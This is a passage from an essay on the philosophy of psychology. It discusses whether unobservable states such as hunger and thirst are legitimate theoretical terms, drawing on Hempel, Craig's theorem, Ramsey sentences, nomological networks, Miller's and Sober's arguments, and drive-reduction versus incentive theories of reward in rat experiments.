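Together, however, the two sentences rule something out. Suppose a rat is in the blocked-path test and takes the path towards L, so that C₁x and E₁x are both true. The sentence about that test then gives us Qx: the rat expects food at L. Suppose the same rat is also in the empty-cup test, so that C₂x is true. From Qx and the sentence about the cup we get E₂x. We have therefore derived

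(C₁x & E₁x) → (C₂x → E₂x)

In words, any rat that takes the path towards L in the blocked-path test will search the cup in the empty-cup test. The same steps show that a rat that does not take the path will not search the cup. The resulting law does not contain Q, and a single rat could refute it by taking the path but not searching the cup.

This makes precise MacCorquodale and Meehl's observation about electric current that several partial definitions of one quantity can all hold only if the measurements agree. According to Hempel, a set of reduction sentences usually both gives a word its meaning and describes the world, though people like to keep these functions separate. If a rat takes the path and ignores the cup, psychologists have to give up one of the two sentences, but logic does not determine which one was the definition and which was the mistake.

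The derivation also tacitly assumes that a rat's expectation survives from one test to the other, since the rat cannot be in both at once. But a rat that has just found an empty cup may well have stopped expecting food. Carnap later added that such tests count only when nothing interferes. A compass needle that swings near a wire is a sign of current, but not during a magnetic storm. Similarly, a frightened rat may expect food and still freeze. Like Meehl's law of effect, the derived law keeps its content only if experimenters check for such interference.

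Partial definitions let scientists extend a term to new cases. If "temperature" had simply meant the reading on a mercury thermometer, nobody could have spoken of temperatures at which mercury freezes or boils. With a partial definition, physicists could add other thermometers and keep the word. Likewise, psychologists who define intelligence by a test that requires reading cannot ask how intelligent a toddler or an ape is. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite concluded that theories must leave their terms partly undefined to grow. Hempel thought this went too far, since scientists can always change a definition. But he agreed that scientists who introduce a partly defined term mean something that exists apart from its known signs, and that this encourages them to look for more signs.

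### Craig's theorem

The dilemma may still hold although we cannot eliminate "expects food" by definition. Even if we cannot translate a word, we may be able to replace the whole theory with one that never uses it. The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that this is nearly always possible.

If a theory that mentions thirst lets us infer "this rat will drink" from "this rat has gone a day without water", then the theory implies the sentence "if this rat has gone a day without water, it will drink", which does not mention thirst. The theory implies an "if ... then" sentence of this kind for every inference it allows from one observation to another. The set of all sentences that the theory implies and that contain only observation terms includes these "if ... then" sentences, so it allows the same inferences.

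The theorems that contain only observation terms form an infinite collection, which would hardly count as a theory if nobody could say what belonged to it. Craig found a mechanical way to produce a set of axioms for it. His method lists, in a fixed order, all the proofs that the original theory allows. Whenever proof number n ends in a sentence with only observation terms, that sentence written n times, joined by "and", becomes an axiom. The repetition does not change the meaning, but it lets anyone check whether a string of words is an axiom by counting the repetitions and looking up the proof with that number. The method requires only that people can mechanically recognise the theory's terms, its axioms and a valid proof.

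If theoretical terms serve only to let us deduce some observations from others, Craig's theorem proves that they are unnecessary, because a theory without them allows the same deductions. But this replacement is a very poor theory. It always has infinitely many axioms, even when a handful would have been enough, and Craig said that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Writing it down also requires a list of the original theory's proofs, so nobody could have discovered it without that theory.

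### A Ramsey sentence for thirst

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had described a more elegant replacement in 1929. Take a very small theory of thirst. Each rat spends ten minutes with a lever that delivers drops of water and then ten minutes with a full bottle. Let D mean that the rat has gone a day without water, S that it has had a dose of salt, L that it presses the lever, W that it drinks from the bottle, and T that it is thirsty. The theory consists of four claims about every rat x:

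Dx → Tx, Sx → Tx, Tx → Lx, Tx → Wx

To form the Ramsey sentence, we join the claims together, replace T with a variable φ, and put "there is a φ" in front:

∃φ ∀x [(Dx → φx) & (Sx → φx) & (φx → Lx) & (φx → Wx)]

The Ramsey sentence for a theory of thirst states that there is some property that every rat has after a day without water or a dose of salt, and that every rat with this property presses the lever and drinks. This sentence doesn't contain the word "thirsty", but we can still deduce from it that a rat will drink after a day without water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), any theory has exactly the same consequences in observation terms as its Ramsey sentence.

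Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time". "She lost her shoe" is neither true nor false by itself, because "she" refers to someone only within the story. Likewise, on Ramsey's view, "this rat is thirsty" can be true or false only as part of the longer sentence that begins "there is a property such that".

The Ramsey sentence does not let Skinner leave out unobserved states, because anyone who accepts it accepts that there is some property between the deprivation and the drinking. Hempel concluded that it avoids hypothetical entities "only in letter" and not in spirit. On his account, asserting that the drives and habit strengths of a learning theory exist strictly means asserting the theory's Ramsey sentence. People can test this assertion as they test the theory, by checking what it implies about behaviour.

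### The phosphorus example

Hempel rejected the dilemma because he did not accept that theories serve only to deduce observations from other observations. Scientists also want theories to be simple and to suggest new research, and Craig's replacements have neither quality. More importantly, scientists use theories to make inferences that are only probable, and a replacement can fail completely to support these.

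His example is a deliberately simple theory of white phosphorus. If something is white phosphorus, it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the surrounding air is warmer than 30°C. The theory gives no observation that is enough to prove that something is white phosphorus.

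Suppose a chemist has a lump that shows all five signs. She concludes that it is probably white phosphorus and predicts that it will burst into flame in warm air. But the theory does not logically imply anything about what she will observe. A lump could show all five signs and fail to burn without making the theory false, because it might not be white phosphorus. Craig's method keeps only what the theory logically implies about observations, so here it yields only logical truths such as "the lump will burn or it will not". The Ramsey sentence is equally uninformative, because a property that nothing has would make it true.

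A follower of Skinner could reply that the chemist needs only the observational rule that lumps with all five signs usually burn in warm air. The rule works once people have tested enough of these lumps. Before then, she can use the theory to apply what chemists have learned from samples they identified in another way, perhaps by how they made them.

The example is less reassuring for psychologists. Because no observation can contradict the phosphorus theory, it has no empirical content in the strict sense. If the lump does not burn, the chemist can say that it was not phosphorus, just as a psychologist can say that a rat with every sign of thirst was not thirsty if it refuses to drink. In practice chemists can check this excuse because they have other ways to identify phosphorus. A psychologist who wants to use "thirst" as Hempel describes needs another way to check whether the rat was thirsty,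 or has to treat repeated failures as evidence against the theory.

In the late 1960s Hempel turned against the framework behind this discussion, partly because scientists rarely describe their evidence in purely observational words. Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, argues that this criticism misdescribes Hempel's own earlier work. The arguments about Craig and Ramsey require only that people already understand one set of words before the theory introduces another. In 1958 Hempel had suggested that "hungry" might be one of the words already understood, since observers largely agree about when to use it. The arguments therefore apply more widely, but they cannot show that "hungry" describes only behaviour.

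### Newman's objection

Hempel thought that a Ramsey sentence commits people to unobserved entities, but the mathematician Max Newman had given a reason in 1928 to think that it commits them to almost nothing. Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning that we know some relation orders things in a certain pattern but not what the relation is.

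Suppose I tell you only that some relation puts three rats in order, A before B before C. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so the set containing (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C) is enough to make my claim true. The claim would also be true of three teacups. As Newman wrote, any collection of things can have any given structure, "provided there are the right number of them". I have therefore told you only that there are at least three things.

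Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, revived Newman's objection and applied it to Ramsey sentences. Russell might have answered that he meant an *important* relation, not an arbitrary set of pairs. But he had also held that we know only the relation's structure, so he could not tell important relations from unimportant ones. Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic and unexplained feature of the world.

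*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) points out that a Ramsey sentence can be false even if the universe contains enough things, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Russell's claim had no observation terms, but a Ramsey sentence keeps those of the theory, and they can make it false. The sentence about thirst, for example, is false if even one rat goes a day without water and then refuses to drink. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, likewise replies that the charge of triviality ignores the role of observation.

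The objection partly survives, as the thirst example shows. Suppose the four observable laws hold, so that rats press the lever and drink after either a day without water or a dose of salt. Let φ be the property "has gone a day without water or has had a dose of salt". Every rat that meets either condition has φ, and by the four laws every rat with φ presses the lever and drinks. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true, but φ describes only what the experimenter did, so the sentence's truth does not require any state inside the rat.

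Demopoulos and Friedman claimed more generally that if a consistent theory's observable consequences are all true, and there are enough things in the world, then its Ramsey sentence is true. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013) argues that this claim needs a small correction, because the theory must also have a model (an arrangement of objects that makes it true) whose observable part exactly matches the actual observations. The correction makes no difference when there are finitely many rats and observation terms.

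Nobody means "has gone without water or has had salt" by "thirst", but to exclude that property, a defender of thirst has to say more than that something plays the role. Some philosophers restrict φ to natural kinds, the properties that mark real divisions in nature. A list of two laboratory procedures is presumably not a natural kind. In *Ramsey equivalence*, Dewar (2017) argues that even with such a restriction, the Ramsey sentence does not capture a theory's structural content.

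Another solution is to keep the word "causes" and say that going without water causes some state, which causes the rat to drink. This rules out the property "has gone a day without water or has had salt", because going a day without water doesn't cause a rat to have that property; it is already one way of having it. The causal claim also goes beyond the four laws. If the state exists, removing it without changing the rat's history should stop the rat from drinking. An experimenter would still have to check that the treatment had not made the rat too ill to swallow.

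### Constructs in a network of laws

Psychologists needed a working answer before philosophers had settled the question, because they were already selling tests of qualities that no single criterion defines, such as anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that people learn what a construct is by learning the laws in which it appears. They called a connected system of such laws a "nomological network". Its laws may connect observable quantities with one another, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with one another. A construct is acceptable without an operational definition as long as at least some laws in its network involve observations.

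Their main illustration is an imaginary test, X, that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) This correlation alone could also mean that X measures academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt their thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern of correlations, including those near zero.

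The construct can also outlast the evidence that first supported it. Alfred Binet's intelligence test originally won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would ask what had affected the teachers' judgments or the child's schoolwork rather than conclude that the test had failed.

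This flexibility makes it hard for any one result to refute a construct. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. To keep these from becoming excuses, they require anyone who changes the network after a failure to test the new version on fresh data. They also hold that nobody can maintain a claim about a construct after repeated failures. A construct in such a network has empirical content only if psychologists follow these rules.

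Contact with observation is also not enough to keep nonsense out of a theory. Hempel shows how to build a mock theory of learning from any set of true generalisations about how animals learn. He takes some axioms of geometry, replaces their terms with meaningless ones, and adds the rule "if these axioms hold, then the generalisations about learning hold". The result implies all the generalisations, but its theoretical terms contribute nothing. Cronbach and Meehl have an answer to such cases, because they allow additions to the network only if the additions lead to new laws that observation confirms or reduce the number of laws needed.

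In psychology the networks themselves are a more serious problem. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that the networks were vague and incomplete, and that psychologists could say what anxiety is only when they knew all the laws involving it. Borsboom (2003) is more critical, writing in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork", which allows too many interpretations to determine what a term means.

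On the network view, "drive" means whatever occupies a certain place in a theory's laws. Hull's drive multiplies habit strength, while Hebb's is activity in a brain system that also keeps thought organised. Because their laws differ, Hull and Hebb used one name for partly different constructs, and evidence for one need not support the other. Changing the laws also changes the construct. If experiments showed that drive adds to habit strength instead of multiplying it, Hull could rewrite his equation, but Cronbach and Meehl hold that altering the network to fit new observations amounts to redefining the construct.

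### Validity as causation

This conclusion is strange if drive is a real state of the animal. People who discover that they were wrong about the moon are still talking about the same moon. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall, and it would be just as valid if nobody had worked out the laws of heat.

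McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that a measure can fail in two ways. The attribute may exist without causing the changes in the measuring device, or it may not exist at all, in which case nothing can measure it. Correlations do not establish that the attribute causes the changes, because two quantities can rise and fall together without either causing the other.

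Experimenters commonly use hours without food as their index of hunger. On the causal account, the hours are not a valid measure of hunger, however closely the two go together, because the hours cause the hunger. Grams eaten could be a valid measure, since hunger may cause a rat to eat more. Cronbach and Meehl also refused to equate hunger with hours since feeding, but for a different reason. If hunger is the body's need for food, it depends on how much energy the animal has used as well as on how long it has gone without eating. On their view, the hours could still be useful evidence about hunger, as long as a law connected the two.

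The network and causal accounts differ most if there is no general drive. Suppose that hunger, thirst and pain each work through separate processes, and that Hull's equation nevertheless predicts behaviour fairly well. On the network view, "drive" could remain an acceptable construct as long as the laws held and it made them simpler. On the causal account, no test could be a valid measure of general drive, because there would be nothing to measure. A test developed for that purpose would still be useful for predicting behaviour, but it would be misnamed. If there is a general drive but Hull was wrong about how it combines with habit, the causal account lets psychologists say they have learned something new about the same drive.

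I find the causal account closer to what Hebb and most other believers in drives meant.

It also adds the causal requirement that the bare Ramsey sentence lacked, which excludes a record of the experimenter's procedures because such a record does not cause a rat to drink. But it explains only what makes a test valid, not how to find out whether a test is valid. To show that drive exists and causes eating, psychologists would still have to vary conditions, compare measures and rule out other explanations, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

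The causal account also affects which experiments count as evidence. Much psychological testing compares individuals and explains the differences in their scores by a latent variable, an unobserved quantity assumed to differ between them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a causal explanation of differences between individuals does not carry over to changes within one individual. Suppose that large rats eat more than small ones and also press levers harder. Eating and pressing will then be correlated across a group of rats, and a psychologist might explain both by differences in "drive", but a given rat need not press harder on the days when it eats more.

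A drive is supposed to rise and fall within a single animal, so comparisons between animals are weak evidence for it. Verplanck and Hayes got better evidence by measuring how much the same twelve rats ate after long and short fasts, but they showed only that fasting changes how much an individual rat eats. To show that a hunger drive is responsible, an experimenter would have to find that the other supposed effects of hunger change along with eating in the same animal, and that a common state causes these changes.

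## When several measures support a single drive

If one state causes several changes in behaviour, those changes should vary together, whichever treatment produced the state. Neal Miller, who had trained under Hull at Yale, used this idea in 1959 to argue for positing thirst. Experimenters can make a rat drink by withholding water, by feeding it dry food or by injecting it with salt solution. They can record how much water it drinks, how often it presses a lever that delivers water, or how much bitter quinine they can add to the water before the rat stops drinking.

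Without thirst, a theorist needs a law for every combination of treatment and measure, so three treatments and three measures require 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all three treatments act on thirst, and thirst acts on all three measures, six links are enough. With ten treatments and ten measures, the numbers would be 100 and 20. With two of each, both approaches need four links, and with one of each, including thirst adds a link. Skinner had this last case in mind when he argued that psychologists could leave out the state between treatment and measure.

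The diagram with a single thirst state rules out results that the diagram with nine separate links allows, so it is more than a tidier version with fewer links.

### How a single state restricts the results

Suppose that thirst has a level, and that each measure depends only on this level and always rises with it. If a meal of dry food makes a rat drink exactly as much as 12 hours without water does, both treatments must have produced the same level of thirst. The rat must then press the lever equally often after each treatment and put up with equally bitter water. Treatments that match on one measure have to match on all of them, as in these invented results:

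| Treatment | Water drunk | Lever presses | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours without water | 8 ml | 40 | 0.02% |
| Dry food | 8 ml | 40 | 0.02% |
| Salt injection | 12 ml | 60 | 0.03% |

We can account for the whole table by supposing that the salt injection produces 6 units of thirst and the other treatments produce 4. Each unit then adds 2 ml of water, 10 presses and 0.005% of quinine. Now change one number:

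| Treatment | Water drunk | Lever presses | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours without water | 8 ml | 40 | 0.02% |
| Dry food | 8 ml | 20 | 0.02% |
| Salt injection | 12 ml | 60 | 0.03% |

No levels of thirst fit these results. The rat drank 8 ml both after going without water and after eating dry food, so it must have been equally thirsty both times. It should then have pressed equally often, but it pressed twice as often after going without water. Nine separate links could produce either table, so the claim that one state mediates every effect has empirical content that the nine links lack.

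The test does not require an exact match. If a rat drinks more after salt than after dry food but presses less, no single level of thirst can explain both results either. The test is stricter if each measure is proportional to thirst, as in the first table. One row and one column are then enough to calculate the other four entries. For example, if a rat that drinks 8 ml presses 40 times, one that drinks 12 ml should press 40 × 12 ÷ 8 = 60 times.

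Disagreement between measures does not always count against a single thirst drive. A rat that can hold only 12 ml will drink 12 ml whether it is very or extremely thirsty, but its lever pressing may still differ between the two states. A salt injection might also make a rat press less by making it feel ill. These explanations are reasonable if someone tests them, for instance by checking whether salt also slows a rat that is pressing for food.

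A follower of Skinner could accept a table that passes. One number is then enough to summarise the treatments, but it need not describe a condition of the rat, because we could calculate it from the rat's history, for example by treating the salt injection as equivalent to 18 hours without water.

### Chains and forks

Variation that an animal's history does not explain is better evidence for a state inside it. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2018) distinguishes causal chains from causal forks. In a chain, a stimulus leads to one response, perhaps through some inner state. Skinner was right about this case, because we cannot determine from data on how often the response follows the stimulus whether there are two states in between, one, or none. In a fork, the stimulus leads to two responses, and the data may favour a model with an inner state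 over one without it.

The difference depends on a relation called screening-off. One fact screens off another from a result if, once we know the first fact, the other no longer helps us to predict the result. If deprivation affects drinking only by making a rat thirsty, for example, thirst screens off deprivation from drinking:

Pr(drinks, given thirsty and a day without water) = Pr(drinks, given thirsty)

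Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we test one rat on 100 days, always after 12 hours without water. The rat is thirsty on half of the days. On a thirsty day it has a 0.9 chance of drinking in the first minute and, independently, a 0.9 chance of pressing the lever. On other days both chances are 0.1. It will therefore drink on about 50 days and press on about 50. The number of days on which it does both will be about

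(50 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (50 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 41

If deprivation instead caused drinking and pressing through separate links, each with a chance of 0.5, the rat would do both on about 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 days. Deprivation would then screen off drinking from pressing, meaning that once we know the rat has gone 12 hours without water, learning that it drank gives us no more reason to expect it to press. If a common thirst state causes both, learning that the rat drank does give us more reason to expect it to press, because the rat was probably thirsty that day.

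This test works only if thirst varies when deprivation does not. If 12 hours without water always produced the same thirst, drinking and pressing would be unrelated from day to day even if thirst caused both. The test therefore depends on what Skinner called a weak spot in the chain, where deprivation does not fully determine thirst. Miller's comparison between treatments does not need this variation. A correlation could also come from something other than thirst, such as a warm room that makes the rat drink more and move about more. Sober holds that the evidence favours a common cause over separate causes only under certain empirical assumptions, and that under others it favours separate causes.

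Sober's own example is a dispute about why chimpanzees steal food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. They may understand that the person guarding the food can see and hear, or they may have learned two separate rules. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) describes Sober's proposal to give the same chimpanzees both tasks close together. Success with the tunnel should make success with the trapdoor more likely if they have some grasp of what the guard notices, but not if they rely on separate rules.

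Andrews objects that a chimpanzee could connect the tasks without any idea of minds. It might classify hiding and keeping quiet together as ways to avoid detection, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid. Its choices would then correlate just as they would if it understood seeing and hearing. The same objection applies to thirst. If drinking, pressing and tolerance of quinine rise and fall together, a single state in the rat probably connects them, but we would not know whether that state was the concentration of its blood, the dryness of its mouth, the activity of some group of nerve cells or something else.

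### Weighing fit against simplicity

Real measurements never match perfectly, and nine separate links will always fit a table at least as well as one thirst state does. Psychologists therefore have to decide how much worse a simple model can fit before they should give it up. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way of deciding, which Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, applied to an earlier set of chimpanzee experiments. An adjustable parameter is a number that the modeller sets to fit the data. We first give each adjustable parameter the value that makes the data most probable, and then calculate

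score = log(probability of the data) − number of adjustable parameters

where the logarithm is the natural one. Akaike proved that, under fairly general conditions, this score is an unbiased estimate of how well the model will predict new data. Extra parameters reduce the score because a flexible model also fits accidents in the old data, which will not happen again.

In the chimpanzee experiments, a subordinate animal could try to take food while a dominant one was present. Subordinates preferred food behind an opaque barrier, where the dominant could not see it, but did not prefer food behind a transparent barrier. They also took food more often if the dominant had been absent when someone hid it. Sober compared two models of these choices:

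- **One kind of belief.** The subordinate forms a belief about whether the dominant saw the food. The model has two parameters: the chance that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant did not see it, and the chance if it believes the dominant did.
- **Separate beliefs.** The subordinate forms beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and whether the dominant was present. Each kind of belief needs its own pair of chances, so the model has six parameters.

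The separate-beliefs model has four more parameters, so it scores higher only if it makes the data more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable. Suppose experimenters test each of six situations 100 times. In each of the four situations where the dominant sees the food or saw someone hide it, the subordinate takes the food 30 times. The subordinate takes it 70 times when the food is behind an opaque barrier, and 80 times when the dominant was absent during the hiding. The one-belief model has to use a probability of 0.75 for both of these last two situations, while the separate-beliefs model can use 0.70 and 0.80. This raises the log-likelihood by 1.34, which is less than the penalty of 4, so the one-belief model scores 2.66 higher. If the counts had been 60 and 90, the log-likelihood would have risen by 12.66, and the separate-beliefs model would have scored 8.66 higher.

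Sober's example resembles Miller's diagram with a single measure, and a model with a common thirst state can do better than one with separate links in the same way. But which model is better depends on the amount of data. If the chimpanzees chose at rates of 70 and 80 per cent over 400 trials in each situation instead of 100, the improvement in fit would be four times as large, at 5.36, and the separate-beliefs model would be better. A single drive may therefore be the best model early in a line of research but not later, even though the animals have not changed.

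The number of causes or arrows in a diagram also affects the score only so far as each one needs its own adjustable parameter. In one of Sober's examples, any number of genes may affect an animal's chance of survival, but the model needs only two parameters if every helpful gene copy adds the same amount. Similarly, if a theorist made Miller's nine links equally strong, the links might need fewer parameters than a complicated theory of thirst.

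Akaike's score estimates a model's predictive accuracy, not its truth. A model known to be false can score better than a true one, which is why Sober calls the method instrumentalist. A good score is enough for someone who uses "thirst" as a summary, but someone who means a real state of the rat needs further evidence. That need is greater because Sober assumes that a chimpanzee's situation completely determines what it believes. He needs this assumption to estimate the chances from observed choices, but it removes the day-to-day variation that could reveal an inner state in a fork.

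### Rats that ate more and worked less

Miller had found a failure of the matching rule nine years before he published his argument for thirst. His student Coons (2014) explains in the memoir *Neal E. Miller* that Miller wanted a new way to make rats hungry. Destroying a small region of the hypothalamus, the ventromedial nucleus, makes a rat overeat until it is extremely fat, and one such rat weighed 1,080 grams. If these rats had all the signs of normal hunger, Miller could use them to test Hull's theory of reward.

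In 1950 Miller, Bailey and Stevenson reported that measures of hunger disagreed in rats with brain damage. These rats ate more than normal rats when the food was very palatable, but they worked less hard to get food and were less willing to eat food that tasted worse. They were hungrier than normal rats judged by how much they ate, but less hungry judged by the other measures, so no single level of hunger fits all the results. Coons writes that this spoiled Miller's plan but taught him to take a variety of measures before drawing conclusions about an underlying state.

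A defender of a single hunger drive can reply that the damage impaired the mechanism that stops eating. A rat with a weak drive that could not stop normally might start reluctantly and then continue for a long time. If so, the rats should eat longer meals but should not start them unusually quickly. Grams eaten, the most common measure of hunger, would then depend on at least two processes. Eating a lot would be good evidence of hunger in normal rats but poor evidence in these.

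Measures can also disagree in rats with undamaged brains. *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats* describes earlier findings that thirsty rats prefer sugar water to plain water in brief tests, but do not press a lever more for sugar water than for plain water. Hungry rats do press more for sugar water. Whether thirst makes sugar more attractive seems to depend on whether the test measures preference or lever pressing.

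### Thirsty rats that are also hungry

Verplanck and Hayes found a different problem, which concerned the border between hunger and thirst. Over 21 hours, rats without food drank only 41% as much as they did when they had food, and rats without water ate only 57% as much as they did when they had water. Withholding one thus partly deprives the animal of the other. The researchers then removed everything for half an hour and measured how much the same twelve rats drank in the next hour, with or without dry food beside the water:

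| Available for the previous 21 hours | Drank with water only | Drank with water and food |
|---|---|---|
| Food but no water | 14.00 g | 15.85 g |
| Neither | 4.18 g | 10.05 g |
| Food and water | 3.20 g | 4.77 g |
| Water but no food | 1.08 g | 7.26 g |

These results fail Miller's test twice. When only water was available, rats deprived of both food and water did not drink significantly more than rats deprived of neither. When food was also available, they drank more than twice as much. Rats deprived only of food drank less than nondeprived rats when offered water alone but more when also offered food, so the order of the two groups reversed.

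The obvious explanation is that drinking depends on more than how thirsty the rat is when the test begins. Verplanck and Hayes thought that strong hunger suppresses drinking, and eating dry food during the test hour would also make the rats thirstier. In a further experiment with 48 rats, they showed how much dry food can increase drinking. The rats had water but no food for about 21 hours. Some then had dry food but no water for an hour, and drank an average of 10.6 grams in the following hour. Rats that had neither food nor water during that first hour drank 1.4 grams.

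So the failures refute the assumption that each need has its own treatment and its own measure, but they do not refute the idea that thirst is a single state. Hours without water are a particularly bad index of thirst, since rats that had gone equally long without it drank 14.00 grams if they had been eating and 4.18 grams if they had not.

This also weakens one kind of evidence for Hull's general drive, which was supposed to strengthen any habit, whatever need had produced the drive. Webb had reported that withholding water affected habits that rats had learned to get food. But rats without water eat much less than usual, so Webb's rats may have been hungry, and his result may not be evidence of a general drive. Kendler found that rats deprived of both food and water learned a simple maze more slowly than rats deprived only of food. If two needs add to one general drive, the rats deprived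 of both should have learned faster.

### Hinde's case against unitary drives

In 1959 Robert Hinde, who studied animal behaviour at Cambridge, argued generally against unitary drives, meaning single variables that each control all of an animal's behaviour of a certain type, such as feeding or nesting. Measures that supposedly reflect one drive often agree poorly. Even when they agree well, the reason may be that several separate processes respond to the same treatment. Hinde also pointed out that the conditions that start, direct and stop a behaviour can differ. A theorist who attributes all three effects to one drive has less reason to look for their separate causes.

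Miller's lesioned rats illustrate this last point. If nobody had made them work for food, "more hunger" would have seemed to fully explain their overeating.

Miller's defenders can reasonably reply that no measure is perfect and that a single drive may still be a useful approximation. Hinde accepted that such concepts could help at an early stage of research. The Akaike score gives a reason to agree with both sides, since a one-state model can predict best while data are scarce, even if several processes are at work. But this defends the drive only as a summary. Reliable disagreement between the measures is still evidence against the claim that a single hunger state causes all the signs of hunger.

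### Whether reward is the reduction of a drive

Hull also used drives to explain reward. He originally proposed that an act becomes stronger when some bodily need decreases after it. Miller and Hobart Mowrer pointed out that someone breathing carbon monoxide needs to escape but cannot detect the gas, and so does nothing. They restated the hypothesis in terms of drives, meaning needs that the animal detects. The strong form of the drive-reduction hypothesis is that nothing works as a reward unless it soon reduces a drive or is closely associated with something that does.

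This hypothesis rules out a great deal, and experimenters could test it by separating the reduction of hunger from the pleasure of eating. In 1952, Miller and Marion Kessen put food directly into rats' stomachs through a tube. The rats learned to turn towards the side of a T-shaped maze where they received it, although they tasted and swallowed nothing. Coons notes that the result supported the idea that reducing hunger is rewarding, but did not exclude taste and swallowing as additional rewards.

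Later experiments suggested that taste matters more. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews several of them. In some studies, rats that could press a lever to feed themselves through a stomach tube did not press it at all. In others, they pressed only enough to get about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would enter their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

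For many researchers, the decisive evidence came from experiments with electrodes. Coons found a site in the hypothalamus where a weak current made even a full rat eat ravenously until he turned it off. The eating passed behavioural tests for normal hunger. According to the drive-reduction hypothesis, hunger is unpleasant and reward consists of getting rid of it, so such a rat should press a lever to turn the current off. Instead, it pressed a lever to turn the current on. Researchers found the same with sites that produced drinking, mating and care of young.

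Coons reported two findings that might have saved the hypothesis. Amphetamine made it harder for the current to produce eating but easier for it to act as a reward, so more than one system must have been involved. At the lowest current that produced eating, the rat would press the lever only if there was food to eat while the current was on. Perhaps strong currents reached a separate reward system, while the weak current produced only hunger, which the rat enjoyed relieving. This defence is coherent, but it gives up the strong form of the hypothesis, because a current that acts through a separate reward system is rewarding without reducing any drive.

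### Incentive theories

Most researchers moved to incentive theories, which explain motivation by the attraction of things such as food and water, and of signals for them. Berridge defends a version, based on work by Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, in which hunger makes food and its signals more attractive but does not by itself push the animal into action.

The two theories make different predictions about places. If hunger is a goad that an animal can come to associate with its surroundings, a rat should eat more in a place where it has often been hungry. Berridge reports that this typically does not happen. Rats do eat more when they encounter a signal for food, even when they are no longer hungry, if they previously ate in its presence while hungry. Miller's laboratory had similarly found that rats could learn to fear a place but not to be hungry in one.

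An even clearer case involves salt. Rats learned that whenever a lever came through a slot in the wall, they got a mouthful of water three times as salty as the ocean. They found the water disgusting and shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, a condition they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt water in their new state.

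Hull's formula, in its simplest form, cannot explain this. The rats had only learned to avoid the lever, so their habit of approaching it had zero strength. Multiplying zero by any amount of drive produces no approach, and a general drive should have strengthened the avoidance. On the incentive theory, the lever's attraction depends on both the rat's present bodily state and what it has learned the lever predicts, so the attraction can change as soon as the bodily state does.

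Incentive theorists still hold, as Hull did, that bodily need and learning multiply each other's effects. Something like his general drive also survives. Stimulation through the same electrode could make a rat eat, drink or mate, and Berridge attributes this largely to brain systems that use the chemical dopamine and amplify many kinds of desire. But when experimenters raised dopamine in part of a rat's brain for an hour, the rat's effort surged only when a signal for reward appeared, and dropped within about a minute after the signal disappeared. Hull's drive should have strengthened whatever the rat was already doing throughout the hour, with or without a signal.

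Incentive theorists also divided what earlier psychologists had treated as a single state. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human infants do. After Berridge and colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the rats no longer sought or ate food, but they still made the same faces in response to sweetness. Berridge calls the process that dopamine supports "wanting" and the one that the facial reactions reveal "liking". In the late 1980s he believed the two always went together, but he says this evidence changed his mind.

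"Wanting" and "liking" are just as unobservable as drive, but each has its own measures and its own causes in the brain, so an experimenter can change one without the other. The drive-reduction theory of reward made equally definite predictions, so it failed when a rat pressed a lever to make itself hungry. Psychologists who had treated drive reduction as a definition of reward would have had no reason to give it up after that result.

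### Neurons for hunger and thirst

Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) point out that biological measures give psychologists another way to avoid circular explanations. Researchers can record activity in a particular part of the brain before an animal acts, and can sometimes produce that activity themselves.

For hunger, the best-known candidates are cells in the hypothalamus that release agouti-related peptide (AgRP). They become active when an animal lacks energy. When researchers stimulate them in a mouse, it eats, even if it has recently had plenty of food. This is much stronger evidence for an inner state than a table of feeding schedules and grams eaten. A fed mouse has not been fasting, so if it eats because of these cells, "hunger" cannot be just a name for the effects of going without food.

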